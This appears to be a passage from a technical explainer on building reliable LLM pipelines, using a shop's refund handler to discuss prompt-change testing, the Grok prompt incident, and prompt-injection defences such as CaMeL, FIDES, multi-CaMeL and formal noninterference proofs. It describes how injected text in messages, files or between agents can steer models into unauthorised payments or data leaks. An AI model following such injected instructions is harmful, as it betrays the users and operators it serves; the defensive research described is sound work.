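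### How developers change their prompts

The shop can also break the chain by editing a prompt. A change to one branch of ordinary code normally leaves the other branches alone, but a model reads the whole prompt every time, so a new sentence can affect any reply. Suppose the third call refuses a refund for a broken vase because the customer threw away the box, and the developer adds "Do not reject claims because of missing packaging". The vase's owner now gets a refund, but a customer who returns an unused kettle without its box might get one too, even if the policy requires the box for unused goods.

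*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 changed prompts from 243 open-source projects. About 30% of the individual edits added something and only 9% removed something, so prompts tend to grow. Developers mostly edited secondary instructions and constraints, and rarely changed the main task.

Developers also seldom recorded their reasons. Of 931 commits (saved sets of changes, each with a short message), 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those had only a vague message such as "Tweak prompts". Only 62, or about 7% of the total, included a specific explanation. A developer who later wonders why a prompt contains an odd sentence usually won't find the reason in the project's history.

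Some edits made prompts contradict themselves. One developer changed an instruction so that it asked for code in chunks of 150 lines instead of 400, but left a later line asking for "the next 400 lines". Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such inconsistencies, about 1% of the changed prompts. The true number could be higher, because they reviewed only the 205 cases that a model had flagged.

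They then tried to find out whether edits had the intended effect. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had test cases or example inputs that let them check. The replies changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits work, but the other 94 show how hard it is for outsiders to check.

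Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, sort the things that can go wrong with a prompt into six groups:

- **Specification:** the instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.
- **Input:** the prompt contains false, irrelevant or malicious material.
- **Structure:** the parts are badly ordered, or the output format is undefined.
- **Context:** the model lacks information it needs or loses track of earlier instructions.
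- **Efficiency:** the prompt or reply is needlessly long.
- **Maintenance:** developers have copied the prompt into several places, not tested it or not documented it.

Maintenance defects can cause the other kinds. For example, if nobody has documented why a strange phrase is in the prompt, a new developer may delete it and bring back the fault it prevented. Tian and colleagues compiled the list of defects from research papers and providers' guidelines, so it does not show how common each one is. They define a defect as a failure in a particular context, which includes the model and its settings. By that definition, a sound prompt can become defective when the model changes, even if nobody edits the prompt.

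Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, counted problems that developers had admitted in their own code. Programmers often leave comments such as "TODO: refine the prompt template" to mark work they have put off, which is known as self-admitted technical debt. Aljohani and Do searched 93,142 Python files that use language models, found 6,042 such comments and classified 998 of them:

| What the comment was about | Comments |
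|---|---|
| Prompts | 66 |
| Settings such as temperature | 45 |
| Frameworks such as LangChain | 43 |
| Cost | 21 |
| Fine-tuning or examples in prompts | 6 |
| Anything not specific to language models | 817 |

Prompts were the largest category specific to language models, but they made up only 6.6% of the sample. The paper also reports that instruction-based prompts are especially prone to debt, because they accounted for 39% of the prompts linked to a comment. Without knowing how common instruction-based prompts are overall, we can't tell whether they attract more debt or are just more numerous.

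Dingler argues that counts like these miss most prompt debt, because developers can't admit to a problem they have no way to see. If the shop has no stored cases for missing parcels, a new template that handles them badly results in no failed test or TODO comment, and the shop learns of the problem from its customers. The argument is plausible, and the scarcity of testable projects in Tafreshipour and colleagues' sample supports it, but debt that leaves no trace in the code is hard to count.

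### Making a change safely

Published advice on changing prompts and models is fairly consistent, although it rests more on experience than on experiments.

The first step is to store everything that determines the model's behaviour as one version. For Dingler this includes the template, the examples, the code that fetches and formats the data, the settings and the identity of the model. A change to any of these creates a new version. The model's name should be as specific as the provider allows. Ma and colleagues point out that the model behind the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" changed without notice, while "gpt-3.5-turbo-0613" referred to a particular release. Chishti and colleagues also record the time of each test, because a model's behaviour may change under the same name.

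Next, the developer needs a fixed regression set for each prompt. Badagi and colleagues recommend including borderline cases, unsafe or hostile inputs, and inputs that once failed and now work. They would check the previously failing inputs first after a model update, since a sentence that fixed a problem with the old model may not work with the new one. They also add a case for every failure in production. When the set grows, the developer has to run the old version on the new cases too, so that its scores can be compared with the new version's.

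The developer then changes one thing at a time. Teams often rewrite their prompts while moving to a new model, and if the score drops, they can't tell which change caused it. Badagi and colleagues advise running the new model with the old prompts before editing them. Ma and colleagues' results suggest treating that first run as a baseline, not a final assessment of the model, because the best prompt for the old model may not be the best for the new one.

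The comparison should cover slices as well as the average. Suppose the shop tries a new model on 200 old complaints:

| Kind of claim | Cases | Correct with old model | Correct with new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 120 | 108 | 117 |
| Late returns | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| Missing parcels | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 179 | 183 |

Overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 91.5%, but accuracy on missing parcels falls from 90% to 67%. If seven of those cases went from right to wrong and none went the other way, luck is an unlikely explanation. Seven changes that were each equally likely to be better or worse would all go the same way only once in 64 times. But a developer who compares 20 slices should expect about one to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance.

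Many datasets have no labels for sorting cases into slices. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool from Adobe in which a model compares the outputs of two other models and describes how they differ. In a study, 12 participants found 165 errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet. The tool is less suitable for counting errors, because in a test on artificial data it found only 38% of the outputs that contained a given error.

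Before release, the results must pass what Chishti and colleagues call a compatibility gate, which blocks an update if any category misses its threshold. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all JSON must be valid, and no code may break a security rule. They chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and they list how to set thresholds as an open problem. Even a threshold of zero violations can let failures through, because 25 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 11%.

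The shop should then release a new version in stages and be able to restore the old one. It might send the new version 5% of complaints, compare the traces with those from the old version, and increase the share if nothing looks wrong. Restoring the old version includes restoring its model, which is possible only while the provider still offers it, so the shop should migrate well before the model's retirement date. The shop should also start with a small share because restoring the old version does not recover refunds that the new one has already paid.

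Testing has to continue after release because the provider may change the model. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the regression set at least once a day and investigating any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in a week. In their example, a travel assistant is told to list non-stop flights first. After an update it sometimes ignores the instruction, and because this produces no error message, weeks pass before anyone identifies the pattern. Daily runs are expensive, though, because each one repeats the whole evaluation even when nothing has changed.

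### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, a change to one prompt caused a public failure at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its policies.

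Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. In one case described in AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025), a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, and Grok answered briefly before turning to the supposed genocide. According to Dingler, this happened in thousands of unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, that many were deleted, and that xAI did not say who had made the change.

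xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Dingler describes publication and mandatory review as version control, and the incident as an example of what happens without it. But Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI said it already had a review process for prompt changes and that someone had got around it. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for a problem with Grok in February.

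If xAI's account is right, the main weakness was that the live system accepted a prompt nobody had approved. A rule that employees must seek review works only if they follow it, just as a spending limit that appears only in a prompt works only if the model follows it. The release system could instead refuse any prompt without a recorded approval and a passed regression test. Even a few ordinary questions, such as the one about HBO, would probably have exposed this change before it reached the public. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for mistakes, but this helps only if Grok is running the published text.

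## How can a chain be protected from instructions hidden in its data?

A customer who writes to the shop can include instructions for the model in the message. The program copies the message into a template, so the model receives the developer's instructions and the customer's words as one text. If the model follows the customer's instructions, the customer has carried out a prompt injection.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, and the command runs because the program pasted the form's contents into its own query. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the values to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for values. The developer can mark where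 the message begins and ends, though some of the programs in Weng and colleagues' call-site study lacked these markers. Even with them, the protection works only if the model treats the marked text as data.

The danger arises when a program combines the template with the customer's message and acts on the model's reply. The template is harmless by itself, and so is the message in an employee's inbox. An injection could make the third call approve a refund that the policy forbids, or make the fifth call include another customer's details in its answer. The injected text can also come from someone other than the customer, for example in a document or web page that the program looks up. Researchers call this an indirect injection.

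### Training models to resist

Model developers train their models to give less authority to instructions that arrive in data. This training has made attacks much harder but has not stopped them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

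Later models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher one against attacks that came through tools and outside content.

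A low success rate doesn't protect the shop for long if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 139 independent attempts would give a better than even chance of success. But real attempts are not independent. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded, and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had independently had the same 17.8% chance, 16 attempts would have been enough to reach 95%. Some targets were probably breached quickly, while attacks on others failed every time. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

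Even if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the chain could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, by the calculation used earlier for clean test runs. Attackers also look for a scenario that works and reuse it, rather than picking scenarios at random.

### Separating the planner from the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that training or filters can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe, because both depend on models that an attacker can fool. They instead propose designing the agent so that once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

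The refund handler already follows this rule in part. The fourth call can only choose from four actions, so no message can make it choose anything else. But its prompt contains the customer's message, which could make the model more likely to choose payment. The shop could leave the message out of that prompt, a measure that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call context minimisation. The message has to stay in the third prompt, because the model needs the details of the complaint.

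In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a more general solution called the dual-model pattern. A privileged model receives the trusted instructions, plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without reading their contents. For example, the privileged model can output an instruction to send the contents of one variable to the address in another, and the code fills in both values.

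This protects the program's control flow (which operations run and in what order) but not its data flow (which values reach those operations). If an injection makes the quarantined model return the wrong address, the mail will go there even though the privileged model's plan is correct.

### A refund request under CaMeL

CaMeL, presented by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, adds protection for the data flow. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that checks CaMeL's plans before they run, describes how CaMeL works. The privileged model writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call after examining it and the labels on its arguments.

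Suppose the shop replaces its fixed chain with an agent and gives it a standing instruction to handle each refund request under the shop's policy. The privileged model might write this plan:

```python
message = read_message(request)
number = ask_quarantined("Find the order number.", message, int)
order = get_order(number)
eligible = ask_quarantined("Does the policy allow a refund?",
                           [policy, order, message], bool)
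if eligible:
    pay_refund(order.number, order.price)
    reply = ask_quarantined("Write a short apology.",
                            [order, message], str)
    send_mail(request.sender, reply)
else:
    pass_to_employee(request)
```

The plan is complete before any model reads the message. For the cracked kettle, the interpreter then goes through these steps:

1. It fetches the message and labels it as coming from the customer.
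2. The quarantined model finds the number 48213. The number inherits the message's label because it came from there.
3. The database returns the order record. Its label names the database as the source and lists the people who may read it, namely the customer who placed the order and the shop's staff. The interpreter also records that the lookup depended on a number from the message.
4. The quarantined model answers that the claim is eligible.
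5. The payment policy checks that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in and that the amount comes from the database. Both are true, so the program pays 39 euros.
6. The quarantined model writes the apology, which inherits the order record's list of readers. The mail policy checks that the recipient is on the list, and the program sends the mail.

If an injected instruction makes the quarantined model return another customer's order number, step 5 stops the payment. If the plan sent the apology anyway, step 6 would block the apology because the sender isn't allowed to read the other customer's record. If the privileged model had written a plan that took the payment amount from the message, the payment policy would block the payment even if the customer was honest.

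The design assumes that the privileged model's instructions are trustworthy, and here they come from the shop. If the program treated the customer's message as the user's request, as many chatbots do, the privileged model would read it and would no longer be separated from untrusted text.

A policy can also be too strict. A rule that no payment may depend on the message would block every refund, because the order number comes from the message. The shop has to decide exactly which kinds of dependence to accept.

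### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, the benchmark most often used for such defences, measures both security and the ability to do ordinary work. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 629 security tests and 97 ordinary tasks, which cover office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that injections are placed where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Code then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether money moved. The benchmark has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a case in which the injection replaced the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could have completed the task.

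CaMeL did much better on AgentDojo than defences that filter tools or rearrange the prompt, at a fairly modest cost in completed tasks, according to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Their own tests used a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. Each of five models faced 949 attacks. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent. The models varied a great deal:

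| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 needed no help against these attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it may still be open to attackers who adapt to it.

The clearest evidence that CaMeL reduces task completion comes from AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks there by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink further as models improve. CaMeL ran without any security policies in these tests, so the losses come from separating the planning from the data, and strict policies could add to them.

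### FIDES: planning one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which uses similar labels but doesn't require a complete plan in advance. The planning model chooses one action, receives part of the result and then chooses the next.

Once a planner has read an untrusted email, any of its later actions may follow an instruction in that email. A simple labelling system therefore treats everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted and blocks any risky action. FIDES avoids this by storing an untrusted result in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs information from the contents, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a type such as true or false. The label on the answer records this type, so a policy can let the planner act on a true-or-false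 answer but not on free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted successful injections by hand where the benchmark had misjudged them. The second column shows the average across the four subject areas without an attack.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 84% | 152 |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 42% | 0 |
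| FIDES without policies | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 50% | 0 |

Policies stopped every attack in both designs. FIDES lost fewer tasks because it kept untrusted text away from the planner. Its lead over the basic agent with policies grew from 8 points to 16 when OpenAI's reasoning model o1 replaced GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably handle the variables better.

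The zeros are partly due to how the experimenters assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection targeted it, so the labels covered exactly the places where the attacks would appear. A real shop doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

FIDES might suit the refund handler in one respect, because its planner could choose steps that nobody had foreseen. For example, it could look at the order record, learn from a true or false answer that the customer reports damage, and then decide to request a photograph. But limiting the answer to true or false is less reassuring here than in most of AgentDojo. Although the answer is too short to carry an instruction, a dishonest customer needs to change only that answer to get a refund.

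### What these designs leave open

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan because the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks this way. One example is an instruction to pay a bill using the details written in it. FIDES with policies blocked many such banking tasks, as its designers intended, because the agent would have been taking instructions from an untrusted file.

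CaMeL's plan must cover every case in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. They also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planner writes code to read results it has never seen. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The plan then used the wrong data because it had no check for this.

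*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests the approach on agents that click and type in ordinary software. Plans for these tasks averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. About half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that did not run. The stronger commercial models kept at most 57% of their usual performance with this design.

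An attacker can also do harm without giving any instruction. In the refund plan, `eligible` decides whether the shop pays. The plan already contains both branches, so a message that fools the quarantined model into answering "true" leads to a payment without changing the plan. An ordinary lie about a cracked lid has the same effect, and would fool an employee too. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and showed that deceptive elements on a web page could make their agent take the branch the attacker preferred. Comparing a screenshot of the page with its code, or asking a second model, made such attacks harder but could not rule them out. The shop can better protect itself by requiring a photograph or an employee's approval for expensive goods, which limits what a wrong "true" can do.

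Someone also has to write the policies and labels, and experience with this is limited. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out partly because choosing among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary. Foerster and colleagues left them out because the same click could close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The refund handler is easier because it has only a few tools, and their effects are clear. Asking an employee to approve every doubtful action would avoid some of the work of writing policies and labels, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired people approve unsafe actions.

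CaMeL's labels can be incomplete. Work on the LLMbda calculus, a formal model of agents, found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependence created when an untrusted value determines which branch runs.

### Injections that cross between agents

CaMeL protects an agent by keeping untrusted text away from its planner. But when one agent gives work to another, the second agent treats the first as its trusted user. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, 0.2% of attacks against CaMeL succeeded, all by exploiting this weakness.

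Suppose the shop has one agent for refunds and another for correspondence. The refund agent has the customer's message summarised and stores the summary in a variable, so its planner never sees the text. The plan includes a request for the correspondence agent to send the summary to the warehouse, and the program inserts the summary into that request. The correspondence agent's planner treats the whole request, including the summary, as an instruction. If part of the injected text survives in the summary, the planner may add a step that sends the order data to an outsider.

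Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an injection in a database of job applications and three agents running on GPT-5.2. Neither the agent that read the database nor the agent that coordinated the work changed its plan, but the third agent, which sent messages, added an email to an outside address. They also proved that if each agent can be asked to use any of its tools and pass on the results, any hierarchy of two or more agents loses the guarantee as soon as one tool returns untrusted data, even if CaMeL protects every agent.

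Under their remedy, multi-CaMeL, each request between agents contains an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can use by name but can't read. The interpreter rejects any request whose instruction depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels on the variables when they pass to the next agent. In the shop, the correspondence agent would receive the instruction to send the summary to the warehouse, with the summary itself in a variable.

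None of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL's on average, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of its existing plan an agent takes. The proof also covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from a single other agent, which excludes, for example, agents that share a memory.

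### Sound guards that fail together

The same loss of information can occur between ordinary security components. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) considers programs that combine several guards, such as labels on data, a policy check and a final permit. Even if each guard works correctly, there may still be a gap between them.

One of their payment examples also applies to the shop. A policy check approves a refund of 39 euros to "the card used for order 48213". The next component, an adapter, has to replace that phrase with a card number before the payment provider can send the refund. If the adapter has a fault or an attacker controls it, it may insert a different number and sign the result. The final guard checks that the signature is valid, the operation is permitted and the amount is right, then issues a permit for exactly this payment. The signature proves only that the adapter produced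 the card number, not that the number belongs to the card the policy check approved.

In Zheng and Yang's system, Continuity, the adapter must also supply a statement from a trusted directory that links the approved card to the number. They set out seven conditions for combining guards safely:

1. The process starts with permission from a trusted issuer.
2. Each component provides what the next one assumes.
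3. Every security-relevant value stays the same or changes under an approved rule, with evidence for the change.
4. No component gives itself more authority, and an untrusted value can fill a protected field only with approval for that exact value.
5. The final permit specifies the exact action.
6. The last guard confirms, immediately before the action, that the permit is still valid and unused.
7. Every route to the same effect passes through such a guard.

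If all seven conditions hold and nobody can forge the signatures, every protected action has a complete chain of valid evidence behind it, even if an attacker controls everything the model proposes. The seventh is easy to overlook, but a strict guard on the refund function would achieve little if the agent could also issue gift cards.

Zheng and Yang tested Continuity on 2,560 simulated attacks, made from 32 kinds of fault in four fields of work. They compared it with less complete combinations of guards:

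| Guards | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy check | 96.9% |
| Policy check with source labels | 84.4% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Policy check and permit | 65.6% |
| Continuity | 0% |

Continuity also completed all 700 harmless tasks, and checking the evidence took about 4 milliseconds. But Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, designed both the faults and the system, and the tests involved no language model. The percentages show the gaps each combination leaves among these 32 faults, not how often real attacks would succeed.

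Continuity also depends on its trusted sources being correct. If the directory lists the wrong card, every later guard will preserve the error. If the shop treated the third call's verdict as a trusted source, a customer who tricked that call into approving a claim would receive the money, and all the evidence would appear valid.

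## What can be proved about a chain of model calls?

Tests can show that a failure is probably rare. A proof can rule it out, but only if somebody has defined the failure exactly. For the refund handler, the shop might want a proof about the code around the calls (it never pays more than 200 euros without approval), the flow of information (one customer's address never reaches another customer), or the model's answers (the third call judges claims correctly).

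A proof about the code can treat the model's reply as arbitrary text. If the program compares the amount with 200 before every payment, the limit holds whatever the model writes. A proof about the flow of information can similarly assume the worst case, that everything the model reads may influence everything it writes. This approach can't prove that the answers are correct, because some possible replies are wrong verdicts. A proof would have to show that the model never produces them, and nobody has a usable mathematical description of either a valid claim or how a large model judges one. Developers can mostly only estimate how often the answers are right.

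### Conversations and labels in LLMbda

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and prove a theorem that covers every program written in it. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that computer scientists use to study programming languages. It adds operations on a conversation, the list of messages that the model receives:

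- `send` adds a message to the conversation.
- `recv` gets a reply from the model, adds it to the conversation and runs it. The reply can be a plain value such as `true`, or program code.
- `fork` runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

Every value has a label. In the paper's examples, a label can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. A result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. The conversation also has a label, which the model's replies inherit. The `assert` instruction stops the program if a value has a label that the developer has not allowed.

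In slightly simplified notation, where `@` means "send, then receive", part of the refund handler might look like this:

```
let message = ["U"]: customer_message in
let eligible = fork (let _ = clear in
                     @(question + policy + order + message)) in
if eligible then pay_refund order else pass_to_employee order
```

The customer's message is untrusted, so sending it makes the temporary conversation and the model's answer untrusted too. After the fork, the main conversation contains none of the customer's text. The `if` depends on an untrusted answer, so every value in the chosen branch also gets the label U. If `pay_refund` begins by asserting that its input is trusted, the program stops there, even though the order came from the shop's own database, because an untrusted answer led to the call.

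CaMeL and FIDES have a built-in separation between a planning model and a quarantined model. An LLMbda program can create the same separation with `fork` and `clear` or use another arrangement, and the theorem applies either way.

Tracking the effects of branches is easy to get wrong. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret account balance is low. CaMeL updates a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so when the balance is high, the variable stays public even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. LLMbda prevents the equivalent leak through a conversation by stopping any program that tries to change a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

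### Noninterference

The theorem establishes a form of noninterference, which means that data an observer is not allowed to see cannot affect what the observer sees. Here, the observer sees only trusted results. If two runs of a program differ only in the customer's message and both are certain to finish, each trusted result must have the same probability in both runs, even if one message contains an injection.

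In symbols, let C be a conversation, e a program and m the level of the observer. Write C₀ ~ₘ C₁ if two conversations look the same to that observer, and ⟦C, e⟧ₘ for the probabilities of the results as the observer sees them. For every m, and for runs that start under the same control-flow label:

if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

The sign ⌣ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible if there is a third set ω that gives every result at least as high a probability as both μ and ν do, and whose probabilities add up to no more than 1. The theorem uses compatibility instead of equality because some runs never finish and others stop at a failed assertion, so the probabilities of the results can add up to less than 1.

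Suppose a program produces one of two trusted results, A or B. With one message the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, and with another they are 0.6 and 0.2. The smallest possible ω assigns 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B, a total of 0.9, so the two distributions are compatible. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 with one message and 0.3 and 0.6 with the other would need an ω that totals 1.3, so the theorem rules them out. If every run finishes, only identical probabilities are compatible. If some runs don't finish, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each result can be at most the average of the two probabilities of getting no result.

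The theorem assumes nothing about the model's honesty or about the code it writes, but it has other conditions:

- Hidden data may affect whether a run finishes. One run reveals little this way, but many can reveal a whole secret. CaMeL has this weakness because its retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels. An LLMbda program can keep its retries inside, but ordinary code that reran the whole program after each failure would bring the leak back.
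- The developer has to label the sources correctly and put assertions in front of sensitive functions. If nobody labels the customer's message as untrusted, the theorem still holds but doesn't protect the shop.
- All tools and data sources have to be part of the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real tools are outside it.

The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and another theorem links it to the mathematical definition. That theorem assumes that each reply is a random draw that depends only on the conversation. A provider would violate this assumption if its model's replies also depended on earlier customers' conversations.

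### What a deliberate exception gives up

Under these rules the refund program can never pay a refund, because its decision always depends on the message. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` instruction that removes the label U from a value. If the shop endorses `eligible`, it gives up the guarantee that a message cannot affect payments.

The code can keep the exception narrow by first restricting the answer to a fixed set of values, as in FIDES. A choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits. A second theorem shows that endorsing cannot expose secrets, so another customer's address keeps its S label whatever the program endorses. A reviewer can find each exception by searching the program for the word `endorse`.

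Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. These are the results with one of the models, MiMo-v2.5:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
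| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The comparison with CaMeL is rough because it used only 16 different tasks, each attempted three times, and because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The missing policies probably explain part of Randori's lead over CaMeL with policies. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the agent's plan would never use, so keeping untrusted text away from the planner was enough to stop them.

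Both successful attacks on Randori occurred with GPT-5.2, on a task that involved reading a file and following its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without `endorse`, Randori blocks this attack, but it also can't complete the task when the file hasn't been tampered with.

### Checking a plan before it runs

LLMbda checks labels while a program runs. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built as an extension of CaMeL, checks the planning model's code before any tool runs. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for every refund on expensive goods, and the model writes this plan:

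```python
damaged = ask_quarantined("Does the customer report damage?",
                          message, bool)
if damaged:
    request_approval(order)
pay_refund(order.number, order.price)
```

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine, a diagram of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. At each point it records which tools the program has already called and which arguments come from untrusted sources. It then gives the diagram to nuXmv, a program called a model checker, together with rules in a temporal logic. The shop's rule of "no payment before approval" could be

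AG(call_pay_refund → request_approval_called)

AG means "in every state on every path". The plan has two paths. If the customer reports damage, the program requests approval and then pays, which satisfies the rule. Otherwise it goes straight to the payment, where `call_pay_refund` is true and `request_approval_called` is false. The model checker returns this second path as a counterexample, and CaMeLoT describes it to the planning model, which can repair the plan by moving the approval request above the `if`. No model has read the customer's message yet.

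CaMeLoT can also prove that something will happen later. For example, the rule AG(call_pay_refund → AF call_send_mail) requires the program to follow every refund payment with a call that sends an email. A run-time monitor such as ContrAgent can only remind the agent to make that call. The proof covers only the call, so the email may still not go out if the mail server is down.

Some rules depend on facts that are unavailable before the run, such as who may read a file. CaMeLoT can fully express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo tools with side effects, and leaves the rest to CaMeL's run-time checks. It also treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan.

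Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT and a simplified CaMeL on a simulated security team's work. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans they had made unsafe, while the simplified CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express. In another test, on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with claude-haiku-4-5, both systems permitted 22 plans that did not accomplish the task, since a plan can obey every security rule and still fail.

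### How guarantees weaken in combination

A contract for a model's answers can hold only with some probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe how to combine such contracts when each component's guarantee provides what the next one assumes. For three components, the probability that all the guarantees hold is

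P = p₁ × p₂|₁ × p₃|₁₂

Here p₂|₁ is the probability that the second component keeps its guarantee when the first has kept its own, and p₃|₁₂ is the probability that the third does when both others have. The formula is exact and doesn't require failures to be independent, but the conditional probabilities are hard to measure. If the developer knows only how often each component keeps its guarantee overall, the safe estimate is

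P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃)]

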